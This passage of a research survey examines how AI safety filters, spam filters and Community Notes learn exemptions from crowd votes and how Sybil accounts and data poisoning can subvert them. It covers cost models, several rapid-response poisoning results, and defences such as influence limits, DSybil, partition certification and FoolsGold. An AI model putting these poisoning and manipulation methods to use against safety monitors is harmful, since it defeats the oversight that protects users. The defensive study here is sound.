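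Each memory is meant for one setting, such as a company with its own privacy rules, which limits the damage from a false exemption. As with F5's firewall, the attacker can use the exemption only against that one customer. An operator that merged all its customers' memories would remove this limit.

### Retraining after an attack

Other filters store what they learn in their weights. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to retrain such a filter from only a few examples of a new attack. A person or a slower monitor must first detect a successful attack. A language model then writes many similar examples, and the operator trains the filter on these and ordinary harmless requests.

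The researchers tested the filter on six types of attack, with three chatbots. After it learned from one example of each type, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for attacks of the same types and more than 15 for variants it had not seen. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. However, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that poisoning about 1% of the training data could cause high rates of both missed attacks and wrongly blocked harmless requests.

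Retraining can also change decisions on unrelated requests, even without an attacker. Choi and colleagues retrained their filter's language model on the same interactions that their memory had learned from. Depending on the set-up, the retrained versions refused an average of 27% or 53% of the harmless requests in one outside collection, compared with 9% for the version with a memory.

Sangfor's system starts each update from the original base model, so the company can discard a bad update completely. Language models write about 4,000 training examples for each new threat, half of them harmless. The process takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time. Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats and left the other to the staff.

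Sangfor's staff still have to confirm each threat before the system learns from it. Ming and colleagues write that they kept this step partly to make the process hard to poison. Customers can alert the staff to a problem, and so can the software, which groups similar unfamiliar conversations and sends an alert when a group reaches 30. An attacker could easily produce 30 such conversations, but this would only prompt a person to review them. The weak point is then the reviewer's judgement, as it allegedly was when Hotmail's staff accepted spam because of falsified votes. Ming and colleagues did not test how well their reviewers resist deception.

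*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a similar rule for a filter that protects AI agents, in which reported errors start an investigation but never change the active policy automatically. The operator uses one set of examples to propose a change and another to test it, and keeps near-duplicates and variants from the same attack campaign in the same set. This helps protect against poisoning because examples that led to a false exemption cannot also be used to approve it. It works only if the operator recognises that the examples belong together, which is harder when they come from many accounts over several months.

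These are individual designs, and there is little research on the problem. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) concludes that work on self-updating filters has not settled whether the evidence behind the updates is safe.

### What AI companies do with reports of wrong blocks

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they learn from users' complaints. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it would gather feedback on false positives and keep refining its filters. It also planned to respond to new attacks by retraining within days to weeks. In a later email, which Fintable (2026) posted online, Anthropic's safeguards team invited customers to report suspected false positives through a form. Staff then review the specific block and use the feedback to help refine the filters.

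OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains why ChatGPT may delay or withhold some answers. A user who thinks a block is a mistake can sometimes give the response a thumbs-down. OpenAI says this feedback helps improve its systems but does not immediately affect the user's account.

None of these documents describes a pooled exception list, on which enough user reports would automatically exempt a kind of request for everyone. Reports could still have a less direct effect, since feedback that "helps improve" a filter may end up in its training data. Neither company says how much weight a report carries, how many reports would lead to a change, or whether it checks that reports are independent. An outsider therefore cannot calculate k × c, the cost of buying enough votes, for either company's filters.

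Both companies grant exemptions to people and organisations they have vetted. Someone whose legitimate security work runs into Anthropic's filters can apply through its *Cyber Use Case* form. Approval can lift blocks on work that has both defensive and harmful uses, such as exploiting a software flaw to test a system, but not on activities that Anthropic considers almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware. An individual's approval covers only that person, and two of Anthropic's access tiers are limited to 75 and 25 approved users. OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access, under which a company with a managed workspace cannot extend its access to customers or other outsiders.

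A crowd of false accounts doesn't help an attacker get this kind of exemption. The attacker needs one approved account, and has to pass the vetting or steal the account from someone who did, much as a malware author might steal an established signing certificate. Anthropic still monitors exempted customers and can turn the filters back on for them. But vetting takes time, and it doesn't help users who are blocked once and don't think applying is worth the trouble.

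### Stored approvals in coding agents

Coding agents such as Claude Code collect another kind of exemption when users tell them to always allow a certain command. It is unclear whether any maker of a coding agent pools these approvals across customers or uses them to decide what the agent may do for other users.

If an operator pooled users' decisions, a few honest but careless users could be enough to exempt a dangerous command. If the decisions in Anthropic's test with paid testers had counted as reports in Kim and colleagues' system, the first 22 testers would have produced roughly 19 votes for allowing the command and three against. With three votes against, 11 in favor are enough to pass the default threshold.

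## Weighting votes by track record or by agreement across groups

Kim and colleagues' filter treats five matching reports the same whether they come from five careful customers or from one person with five accounts. The mail filters described earlier give accurate reporters more weight, but Zheleva and colleagues tested that defence only against simulated attackers of their own design. Other researchers have proved limits on the damage any attacker can do, under certain assumptions.

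Most of this work concerns recommender systems, which suggest films, news stories or files based on other people's ratings. A learned exemption is also a kind of recommendation, from the crowd to the monitor, to leave an item alone. But someone who follows a bad film recommendation finds out by watching the film, while a monitor's users may never learn that an exemption was wrong.

### The influence limiter

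The influence limiter, published in 2007, gives new raters almost no influence and increases it only as their ratings prove useful. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe how it works for one user, the target, who receives the recommendations:

1. The system predicts how the target will rate an item.
2. Another user rates the item, and the system records how much this changes the prediction.
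3. If the target later rates the item, the system checks whether the change made the prediction better or worse.
4. It credits the rater with any error removed, or charges the rater for any error added.
5. On the next item, it limits the rater's influence so that even the worst possible charge cannot exceed the accumulated credit plus a small starting allowance.

The allowance is L / m, where L is the total damage the operator will accept and m is the number of false accounts it wants to withstand. If L is 1 and m is 1,000, each account starts with 0.001. An account that has removed 0.3 units of error can then add at most 0.301, for a net damage of 0.001. A thousand such accounts can therefore do at most 1 unit of net damage, however few honest raters there are.

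The order of the votes matters. A rater who repeats what earlier raters established gains almost no credit, because the prediction was already right. To build up credit, an attacker has to provide information the system did not yet have.

The system also ignores some of what honest newcomers know. Resnick and Sami proved that the information it discards from each honest rater is at most proportional to log(m / L). In 2008 they proved that any system with the same guarantee must discard an amount that grows at the same rate in the worst case, because an informed rater looks much like a lucky guesser until many ratings have come in. Because this growth is logarithmic, preparing for a million false accounts instead of a thousand only about doubles the loss, but a system that had to withstand an unlimited number would have to ignore everyone.

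The loss also matters less to prolific raters, who soon earn their influence, than to someone who votes five times in ten years. Most users who click "not spam" probably vote rarely.

For a monitor, the main weakness is that the guarantee covers net damage across all items, not the damage on any single one. An attacker could gain influence by correctly rating hundreds of harmless files, then use it all to get one malicious program exempted. That tradeoff may be acceptable for film ratings, but for a monitor, one dangerous exemption can outweigh all the attacker's useful votes. The operator could penalize errors on dangerous items more heavily, but it would first have to know which items are dangerous, which is what it wanted the crowd to help determine.

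Resnick and Sami also point out that their measure counts only a rating's immediate effect on the prediction for that item. A rating can do further harm by misleading the system about other items later. This causes most of the harm when an operator trains a chatbot on votes, because a vote on one answer changes the answers other people receive.

The limiter works only if the target later rates the item. If the target never does, the attacker loses no credit for the false vote. If the rating arrives late, the same credit could support several false votes at once. An account with a credit of 0.3 that voted on 50 items before the target had rated any of them could do up to 15 units of damage. The operator could set credit aside for every pending vote, but honest raters would then run out of influence too.

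### DSybil

In *DSybil*, Yu, Shi and colleagues proved a limit for a slightly different task. Their software chooses items, such as news stories, for a user, Alice, who considers each item either good or bad. It gives every other voter a trust score that starts at zero and is based only on Alice's experience. The only possible vote is that an item is good.

With the settings the researchers chose, and a trust threshold of 1, the rules are:

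- If the trust of an item's voters adds up to at least 1, DSybil may recommend the item. If no item reaches 1, it recommends one at random.
- If Alice likes an item that was below 1, the voters who had no trust share 0.5 equally. DSybil then doubles the trust of everyone who voted for the item.
- If Alice likes an item that had already reached 1, nobody gains anything.
- If Alice dislikes an item, DSybil halves the trust of everyone who voted for it.

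Suppose one honest user and 99 false accounts vote for the same story, DSybil picks it at random, and Alice likes it. Each voter gets 0.005, which doubles to 0.01. The false accounts now have 0.99 between them, just too little to get a story recommended. They vote for another good story, which DSybil also picks at random, and their total rises to 1.98. They can now get a bad story recommended, but when Alice dislikes it, their total falls back to 0.99. They cannot push another bad story until they have helped Alice again.

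Meanwhile, the honest user's trust doubles whenever Alice likes a story that the user voted for and that was below the threshold. After seven more doublings it reaches 1.28, and from then on this user's vote alone is enough. With more false accounts, the first reward is split into smaller shares, but doubling makes up for this quickly:

| Voters who share the first reward | Trust of each voter afterwards | Further doublings until one voter alone reaches 1 |
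|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 7 |
| 1 million | 0.000001 | 20 |
| 10 billion | 0.0000000001 | 34 |

The formal limit on the expected number of bad recommendations has the same logarithm in it:

bad recommendations ≤ (1 + 2p) / (p × f) × D × log₂(4 × (W + M)), with the logarithm rounded up

Here p is the share of items that are good. D is the number of honest voters with Alice's taste needed for a share f of the good items to have a vote from at least one of them. W and M are the largest numbers of honest and false voters on any one item. If p is 0.5, f is 0.6 and D is 5, increasing W + M ten-thousandfold, from a million to ten billion, raises the limit on bad recommendations by less than two thirds, from about 730 to 1,200.

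Yu and colleagues also proved that no other method can do better by more than a constant factor. Some apparent improvements do much worse. For example, if DSybil recommended the item with the most trust instead of picking at random when no item reaches the threshold, the attacker could repeatedly outvote the honest voters by one account, and the damage would grow in proportion to the number of false accounts.

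The test on real data used votes from Digg, a website where readers voted for news stories. From August 2007 to July 2008, 496,622 users cast nearly 45 million votes on 36,103 stories. The researchers added an equal number of invented bad stories and imagined a user, Alice, who read 20 stories a day and shared her taste with only 1% of users. They calculated that, in the worst possible attack, with up to 10 billion false voters on each story against an average of 1,239 honest ones, at most about 12% of the stories recommended to Alice would be bad. If she had used DSybil for a day before the attack began, this would fall to about 6%, and after a month to about 4%.

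Nobody attacked Digg for the study, so these percentages are calculated upper limits. They also depend on a few users voting far more often than the rest. At a popularity of 1%, fewer than five users with Alice's taste had together voted for 60% of the stories. If everyone on Digg had voted equally often, reaching that share would have taken about 240 such users.

That assumption is least likely to hold for the items that are hardest for a monitor to classify. Alice needs only some good stories and never notices the ones DSybil leaves out, so the prolific voters don't have to vote on every story. But a monitor has to decide about every file or message that arrives, even a file that nobody else has.

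DSybil also learns by letting Alice try random items. A monitor that released random unknown programs onto people's computers to find out who had voted correctly would be worse than no monitor. Experts could test the random items instead, but the monitor would then learn only as fast as they could test. DSybil also needs a verdict on each item it uses, and Alice's verdict can be wrong. A program that secretly copies files would look good to her, and DSybil would double the trust of everyone who had recommended it.

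### SybilGuard and SybilLimit, which rely on who knows whom

In *SybilGuard*, Yu et al. (2008) considered reputations based on past behaviour an insufficient defence, because an account can behave well at first and attack later. Their system therefore assesses accounts by their place in a network of people who know and trust one another, not by how they vote.

An attacker can easily create a million accounts and link them all to each other. But to link a false account to an honest user, the attacker must persuade that user to accept the link. The network therefore has an honest region and a false region, with few links between them.

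SybilGuard uses this by sending each account's identity along a random route through the network. At each account, the link a route arrives on determines the link it leaves on, so two routes that cross the same link in the same direction stay together afterwards. An existing member accepts a newcomer only if their routes meet and the newcomer has registered where they meet. Routes from the false region can reach honest members only through the few connecting links, where they merge. Because the routes have limited room for registrations, the number of false accounts that get in depends on the number of connecting links, not on how many accounts the attacker creates.

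In a simulated network with a million honest users, SybilGuard accepted nearly 2,000 false accounts for each link between the attacker and an honest user. *SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, reduced this to about ten. To outnumber the honest users, an attacker would then need links to about 100,000 of them instead of 500.

A safety monitor's threshold is usually much lower than that. To meet F5's default of 20 sources, an attacker would need 20 accepted accounts, which about two connecting links would provide. Yu and colleagues gave a similar argument for designing DSybil. Suppose a network has a million users with ten links each, and 1% of users, or 10,000, vote on an item. An attacker who compromises 1,000 honest accounts gains about 10,000 links. Even at one false account per link, the attacker can match the number of honest voters. A better design could not reduce that rate much,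 because Yu and colleagues had already proved that any method of this kind must accept on the order of one false account per link.

The method's assumptions have also turned out to be weaker than they looked. SybilLimit requires the honest part of the network to be "fast mixing", meaning that someone who follows links at random soon becomes about equally likely to be on any link. Yu and colleagues found that 10 to 20 steps were enough in data from Friendster, LiveJournal and a database of computer science publications. But many social networks consist of close communities with few links between them. These defences in effect detect the community around a trusted user, so they have trouble distinguishing a remote honest community from a false one. This gives attackers more room in networks that are more sharply divided into communities.

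In some real networks, attackers can also make many links to honest users, perhaps because people accept requests from strangers. An attacker can make large gains against SybilLimit over time by rearranging links as the network changes. Schoenebeck, Snook and Yu add in *Sybil Detection Using Latent Network Structure* that methods of this type miss a simple kind of attack already seen on online services, and seem inherently unable to detect it.

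The co-location check that Wang and colleagues proposed for Waze uses the same idea with physical meetings instead of friendships. Meetings are harder to fake than friend requests, so it is more plausible to assume that few links connect fake accounts to real ones. A firewall or virus scanner has neither kind of network to use.

Unlike the influence limiter and DSybil, these defences work even if nobody ever finds out whether a vote was right, because they evaluate only the accounts. For the same reason, they don't protect against honest users who vote wrongly, such as the testers who let Claude Code run a dangerous command.

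### How Community Notes measures agreement

The social network X uses votes to decide when to add a correction to a misleading post. Under its Community Notes system, users write short notes and other users rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, so a large group with one opinion should not be able to get a note displayed by numbers alone.

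Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out the formula at the core of the system:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

A rating of helpful counts as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. The first term, μ, is the average across all ratings, and iᵤ measures how generous the user is. The user's factor fᵤ and the note's factor fₙ are positions on a single scale, which in practice usually corresponds to political orientation. If both are on the same side, their product is positive and the formula predicts a higher rating. The remaining term, iₙ, is the helpfulness that political sympathy and generosity do not explain. The software sets all these values to fit the ratings as closely as possible, and displays a note only if iₙ is above 0.40.

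In a simplified example, μ is 0.17, and every user has average generosity and is at either +0.5 or −0.5 on the scale. The calculation leaves out a penalty that pulls the values towards zero.

| Who finds the note helpful | Share of helpful ratings | fₙ | iₙ | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 100% | 0 | 0.83 | Yes |
| One side, when both sides rate equally often | 50% | 1 | 0.33 | No |
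| One side, when it rates nine times as often | 90% | 1 | 0.33 | No |

In the last row, nine out of ten ratings are favourable, but the note fails just as it does when opinion is evenly split. A simple threshold on the number of distinct sources would have passed it.

This strictness keeps most notes from appearing. Of the 1.85 million notes users had written by January 2025, X rated 7.9% as helpful, while 88.1% were still waiting for more ratings. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that the company NewsGuard found no note on 93.1% of the false claims it examined before the US midterm elections. Writing more notes would not necessarily help. DiResta's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) reports that six AI writers run by X now dominate the system, but a note still needs enough raters with different views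 to agree on it.

### Manufactured agreement

The formula estimates a user's position only from their earlier ratings. Someone with several accounts can therefore give them different rating histories, so that they appear to disagree about politics, and then use them all to support the same note. Selvam and colleagues call the result "synthetic consensus". They simulated the attack using X's published data.

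They calculated how many extra ratings would lift recent notes above the 0.40 threshold. Fewer than ten would have been enough for 7.0% to 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores, depending on how extreme the false accounts' positions could be. Among all notes below the threshold, the share was 27% to 32%. Fewer than ten ratings would not have lifted any of the notes that X had scored low enough to call unhelpful.

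X requires raters to have a phone number from a trusted carrier, which the researchers priced at about $3 a month. Ten accounts and ten votes would cost about $30.50 per note, almost all of it for the phone numbers. In the cost model, requiring agreement across groups has hardly raised k, because the attacker needs accounts that appear to come from two groups instead of one, but both kinds cost the same to create.

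The attack also works in reverse, to remove a note that X already displays. A flaw in the formula occasionally makes a "not helpful" vote raise a note's score. When all of a note's supporters are on one side, an unfavourable rating from someone further out on that side can make the note appear to go against that side's politics. The formula then treats the supporters' approval as a sign of quality instead of political sympathy, and raises the score.

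As a countermeasure, X has since begun asking some contributors to rate particular notes, and it calculates a second score from those ratings alone. If the two scores differ too much, X does not display the note. An attacker cannot choose which accounts X asks, so if X asked 1% of users, the attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, and the price per note would rise to about $3,000. This is a good defence because honest users can still rate whatever they like. It works less well for rare items, since a 1% sample of a small crowd may contain nobody.

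The estimate of $30.50 covers only the core formula. X also looks for accounts that keep voting together, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four favourable ratings from each side. A displayed note also attracts new ratings, which may cause it to be hidden again. However, the researchers used a simple search for the most effective votes, and a better search might need fewer votes. Four of the researchers work on Community Notes at X, so they know the system well but also have an interest in its reputation.

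### Suppressed notes

A false post without a note looks like any other post, so blocking a note has much the same effect as granting the post an exemption. An attacker can block a note by withholding agreement instead of faking it.

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 users. Because they had generated the data themselves, they knew which notes were really helpful. When about 12% of raters consistently voted against helpful notes, the system displayed only unhelpful notes.

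Dishonest raters who opposed only the helpful notes from one political side could suppress all of them when they made up about 20% of raters. Notes from the other side were unaffected. If the honest raters were polarised or preferred to rate one side's notes, as little as 5% could be enough to suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

To guard against such raters, X's code ignores anyone whose ratings match the system's final verdicts less than two thirds of the time. In the simulation, this filter removed dishonest raters fairly well while they were few. Once they made up about 12% of raters, they had changed so many verdicts that their votes counted as accurate, and the filter stopped working. A mail filter that judges reporters by the outcome of the vote can fail the same way, but that seemed to require most of the voting weight. An eighth of the raters was enough in the simulation because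 a note needs broad support, which a minority can withhold.

Gaining control of 12% of a large crowd is still expensive. X's data contained about 1.15 million raters in June 2025. If all of them were still active, an attacker would have to add about 157,000 accounts to reach that share, at a cost of roughly $470,000 a month. Suppressing a single note should be far cheaper. Truong and colleagues tested simulated raters and left out some of X's later safeguards, so the exact percentages may not apply to the live service.

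Real groups have tried something similar. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a channel called Shadow of Ezra on the messaging service Telegram, with more than 160,000 subscribers. After a note corrected a false claim and X rated it helpful, the channel asked its subscribers to vote against it. The note lost that rating about a day later. It is unclear whether the subscribers' votes caused this, but researchers found at least 20 other such requests by this channel or another.

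A safety monitor could reverse the rule and exempt an item only if people who usually disagree both consider it harmless. Anyone who withheld agreement would keep the block in place, which would cause a false positive rather than a false negative. To get something dangerous exempted, an attacker would have to fake agreement, and X's random sampling makes that hard.

But it is hard to decide which groups should have to agree. Grouping voters by political orientation makes sense for corrections to political posts, but means little for a firewall rule or an unfamiliar program. An operator might instead require agreement among customers in different countries or industries. An attacker can imitate such customers too, and nobody outside dentistry would ever vote for a program made for dentists in Norway.

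Community Notes also has no independent measure of truth. It counts a note as helpful when different groups agree that it is. That standard may be as good as any for a disputed political claim, but a malicious program is still malicious even if people in every group have installed it without noticing anything wrong.

### Proof of personhood

All these defences would be stronger if each person could have only one account. Proof of personhood lets users show that they are human and have not already registered under another name. In the simplest method, a central authority checks a passport or another document that belongs to only one person.

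Yu and colleagues object that such checks raise privacy concerns and scare users away. People may reasonably not want a record linking their passport to everything they have reported to a spam filter. A worldwide service would also need an authority that all its users trust, and Yu and colleagues consider finding one difficult or even impossible.

Cryptography can address the privacy objection by letting a service check that a person has not already voted without learning who they are. An issuer checks the person's passport once and signs a digital credential without seeing its contents, so it cannot recognise the credential later. The user's phone then uses the credential to derive a pseudonym that stays the same within a service but differs between services. The service can detect a second vote from the same person but cannot look up their passport, even with the issuer's help.

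This answers much of the objection, but the issuer still learns who has applied, and people without suitable documents cannot take part. A dishonest issuer could also invent as many people as it liked, and the privacy that protects honest users would make the invented ones harder to find.

The largest benefit to the operator may be that bans last, because someone with a single credential cannot start again under a new name. The operator could also prepare for fewer false accounts, so an influence limiter would discard less of what honest newcomers know. Preparing for 100 false accounts instead of a million would cut that loss to about a third.

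Attackers could still rent credentials from real people. If each credential rents for $20, the ten votes in the Community Notes example cost $200 instead of $30.50, and 1,000 votes cost $20,000. An attacker who needed 1,000 votes would then lose money on the $10,000 exemption from the earlier examples, unless they could use the same people several times. Spammers have allegedly hired real people before, to vote on Hotmail messages. Shadow of Ezra's subscribers, if they are real people, would pass every check and wouldn't need to be paid.

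### When nobody learns that a vote was wrong

An operator that weights votes by accuracy can supply some of the missing verdicts itself. It could hide files that experts have already examined among the unknown ones and see how people vote on them. This would expose careless voters, including most of those who approve everything, but not an attacker who knows which item matters and votes honestly on all the others. The test items would even help such an attacker build a good record.

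Checking new exemptions is more promising than sampling everything the monitor lets through, because there are far fewer new exemptions and a larger share of them are poisoned.

Suppose experts check a random share q of new exemptions before they take effect. They recognise every poisoned one, and the operator then closes all the accounts that voted for it. The attacker gets an average of (1 − q) / q exemptions before the first one fails. With 1,000 accounts at $12 each, as in the earlier example, the cost works out as follows:

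| Share of exemptions checked | Average number obtained before one fails | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | $121 |
| 10% | 9 | $1,333 |
| 50% | 1 | $12,000 |

If an exemption is worth $10,000, the operator has to check about 45% of exemptions to make the attack unprofitable. If an account cost $100 instead of $12, checking about 9% would be enough. Making accounts more expensive therefore reduces the expert time needed for checks as well as the number of votes required.

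The calculation overestimates how much the experts would catch. Experts who checked every exemption once would still have missed AIR's skill, because the company changed the linked web page after the review.

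## Training filters so that a few contributors cannot change a verdict

When a new exemption is stored in a model's weights, experts have no entry to look up and check. An operator can instead train its filter so that a few contributors have little effect on it, and test each new version before release.

### Rejecting examples that do harm

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on SpamBayes, an open-source filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. The assumed target was an organisation that regularly retrains the filter on everyone's mail and correctly labels the attacker's messages as spam. Training on them raised the spam scores of ordinary words. When the attacker's messages made up 1% of the training mail, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages, which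 made it useless.

The 1% figure understates the attacker's share because the attack messages were very long. At 2% of the mail, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other messages combined. A limit on the number of messages per sender would therefore have missed much of the attacker's influence.

This attack makes the filter block legitimate messages, though a user who gives up and turns the filter off exempts every message. The researchers did not let the attacker label messages as legitimate, which anyone who can click "not spam" can do. They noted that this ability could allow stronger attacks that put spam in the inbox.

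A defence called Reject On Negative Impact tests each message before the filter learns from it. The software trains one filter on 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one, then compares their errors on 50 test messages. It repeats this five times with different samples and discards the new message if adding it clearly makes the results worse. In a small trial, each attack message reduced the number of correct verdicts on legitimate mail by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cutoff between those two figures caught every attack message and discarded no ordinary spam.

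The test failed against an attack aimed at one particular future message, because none of the 50 messages resembled the target. The test would probably miss a poisoned exemption for one rare kind of danger for the same reason.

Testing votes one at a time can also miss harm that builds up gradually. Suppose a dangerous message is 0.3 points above the limit for blocking, and each false vote lowers its score by 0.01. No single vote changes a verdict, so each one passes the test, but 30 of them together bring the message down to the limit. The operator could test votes in batches, but would have to know which ones belong together. The test also takes a lot of computation, because each message requires ten training runs. That is feasible for a filter that counts words but not for a large language model.

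### A guarantee from dividing the data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proved a limit on the effect of poisoning that holds even if nobody recognises the bad examples. Their method divides the training data into many parts using a number calculated from each example's content, trains a separate classifier on each part, and returns the most common verdict.

Suppose 1,000 classifiers judge a message, and 700 would block it while 300 would allow it. An attacker who adds one training example affects only one part, and therefore at most one classifier. In the worst case, that classifier switches from "block" to "allow", and the lead shrinks by two, from 400 to 398. After 200 additions the result is at worst a tie. If the operator treats ties as blocks, the verdict is certain to survive 200 additions, whatever they contain:

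guaranteed number of additions or removals = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

Altering an example counts as removing one and adding another, which can affect two parts of the data, so the guarantee covers only 100 arbitrary alterations. It covers 200 if the attacker can change only labels and the software ignores labels when it divides the data.

The price is accuracy, because each classifier learns from much less data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits and on small photographs:

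| Test | Parts | Accuracy without an attack | Changes that half of the verdicts are certain to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs, only labels at risk | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| Photographs, only labels at risk | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

With 250 parts, each classifier trained on only about 200 photographs, and accuracy fell so far that the guarantee also became weaker. The results were much better when attackers could poison only the labels, because every classifier could then use all the photographs and only the labels had to be divided. A monitor could use this version if its operator supplied the items and the crowd supplied only votes, but a mail provider couldn't rely on it, since a spammer can both send messages and vote on them.

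The guarantee is only that a verdict won't change, so the verdict can still be wrong. If 50 training examples concern some rare danger, at most 50 of the 1,000 classifiers were trained on one. The remaining classifiers, at least 950, have to classify it based on more common cases, so "allow" could win without any attack.

### From examples to accounts

A guarantee against 200 added examples gives little protection if one user can cast 200 votes in an afternoon. The remedy is to divide the data by account, as Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did in *FLCert*, which assigns each user to a group by user ID and trains one model per group. A malicious user can then affect only one group's model, however many examples they supply. The guarantee in the example above would cover 200 malicious accounts instead of 200 added examples.

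They tested this on handwritten digits with 1,000 simulated users in 500 groups. With 100 malicious users, the system was guaranteed to classify at least 81% of the test images correctly. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) described a predecessor that guaranteed 88%, but with only 20 malicious users in 1,000.

In the cost model, such a guarantee sets a minimum for k, the number of accounts an attacker needs. With 700 votes to 300, k is at least 201. At $12 per account, the attack would cost at least $2,412, so an attacker could still profit from an exemption worth $10,000. Accounts would have to cost about $50 each to rule that out.

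Each fake account counts toward the number of malicious users the guarantee can tolerate. A user cannot change an ID to move to another group, but can register again, and Cao and colleagues point out that one powerful computer can simulate many smartphones. Adding honest users doesn't raise the minimum number of malicious accounts needed to change a verdict, which remains 201 for a service with 100 million users unless the operator creates more groups. In practice the attacker would probably need far more accounts, because one user among 100,000 in a group could rarely change that group's model, but the proof doesn't cover this.

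### Certified language models

Majority voting suits a filter that outputs "block" or "allow". A chatbot's answer is harder to protect because each word depends on the words before it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) solved this by having the models vote on each token (a word or part of a word). Because most changes of wording are harmless, they also calculated how many training examples an attacker would have to change to produce a particular harmful answer.

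In the researchers' largest test, an AI agent had to choose the right tool from a set of 150. They divided 50,000 training examples among 500 small models. For half of the test requests, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the agent choose a wrong tool. The agent chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before this training. However, running the 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. Running them all at once would remove the delay but require much more hardware.

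The guarantees were weaker for preference data. Ghitu and Wicker used 20 parts, so they could not guarantee that any verdict would survive more than nine changed examples. With nine changed, they could guarantee in only 26% to 55% of cases, depending on the model, that the answer would not begin like the harmful one. Calculating the guarantee jointly for many requests raised this above 90%, because the attacker has to spread the same nine changes over all of them. The higher figure helps little when an attacker wants just one exemption.

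When an actual attack poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than the method's proven guarantee covers, the method still reduced the attack's success in every test, in one case from 49% to 6%.

Yang and colleagues' defence removes the most influential preference pairs. They proved a different sort of limit for it, on how far a given number of reversed labels can move the model from the one that honest data would have produced. For a given amount of poison, the limit is loosest when the remaining data contains little information about some feature of the answers, so it may still allow a large change where few people have voted. The theorem also applies mainly to a simplified type of model.

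### Filters trained on data the operator never sees

Some operators cannot divide the training examples or check their labels, because the examples never leave the users' devices. In federated learning, which protects privacy in this way, each phone or organisation trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the weights, called an update. A server averages the updates and distributes the new model. Google has used the method to predict the next word on its phone keyboard.

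*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) showed that two false participants could corrupt a model trained with ten honest ones. The honest participants were training the model to read digits, and each held examples of one digit. The false participants joined with pictures of the digit 1 labelled as 7. The finished model read 96% of 1s as 7s, while its accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. The attackers only had to outnumber the one participant who held real 1s. Similarly, an attacker who votes on a chatbot's answers competes only with people who have voted on the same subject.

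Their defence, FoolsGold, assumes that false participants with a common goal send updates that look alike. The server adds up each participant's past updates, because single updates vary at random, and compares the totals for every pair. A similarity of 1 means that two participants push the model in exactly the same direction, and 0 means that their directions are unrelated. In simplified form, each participant then receives

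weight = 1 − highest similarity to any other participant

Suppose 990 false participants have a similarity of 0.99 to one another, while ten honest ones have a similarity of 0 to everyone else. Each false participant gets a weight of only 0.01, but their combined weight is 9.9, almost equal to the honest participants' 10. FoolsGold therefore spreads the weights apart. At its standard setting, weights below about 0.38 become 0 and weights above about 0.62 become 1. In a test with the same numbers of participants, the attack failed with this step and succeeded without it.

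Fung and colleagues also tested an attack much like a poisoned exemption. Five false participants labelled several kinds of malicious traffic as normal in the training data for a model that detects network break-ins. FoolsGold stopped this attack too. It was weakest against a single attacker, whose updates resemble nobody else's. An older method that discards the most unusual updates can deal with a lone attacker, and the two methods worked well together.

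These tests didn't cover a problem with learned exemptions. If 10,000 people want the same newsletter out of the spam folder, their updates should look alike too. FoolsGold could mistake this honest agreement for an attack and ignore it, even though the operator hoped to learn from it. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of participants, as *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out. A thousand participants form about 500,000 pairs, and a million form about 500 billion.

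### When false participants stop looking alike

An attacker who knows about FoolsGold can vary the updates that the false participants send. Fung and colleagues found that this makes each update less effective, so a cautious attacker might need at least ten false participants for every honest opponent. But that is not much of an obstacle where participants are free to create.

A later experiment was less favourable to FoolsGold. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) divided the records of 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals, which together trained a model to predict deaths. They compared FoolsGold with two other defences. One takes the median of the updates instead of the average, and the other accepts updates only from hospitals with a credential from a licensing authority. The scores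 measure how often the model ranks a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, and guessing would score 0.5.

| False hospitals | FoolsGold | Median | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, all sending the same random update | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 10, trained on real records with the outcomes reversed | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.87 |
| 5, sending varied random updates | 0.46 | Unaffected | Unaffected |

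In the last row, the false hospitals resembled one another less than the honest ones did, because honest hospitals learn from the same medical facts. FoolsGold gradually shifted all the weight to the false hospitals. The median remained reliable while false hospitals were a minority, but could fail once they made up half of the participants.
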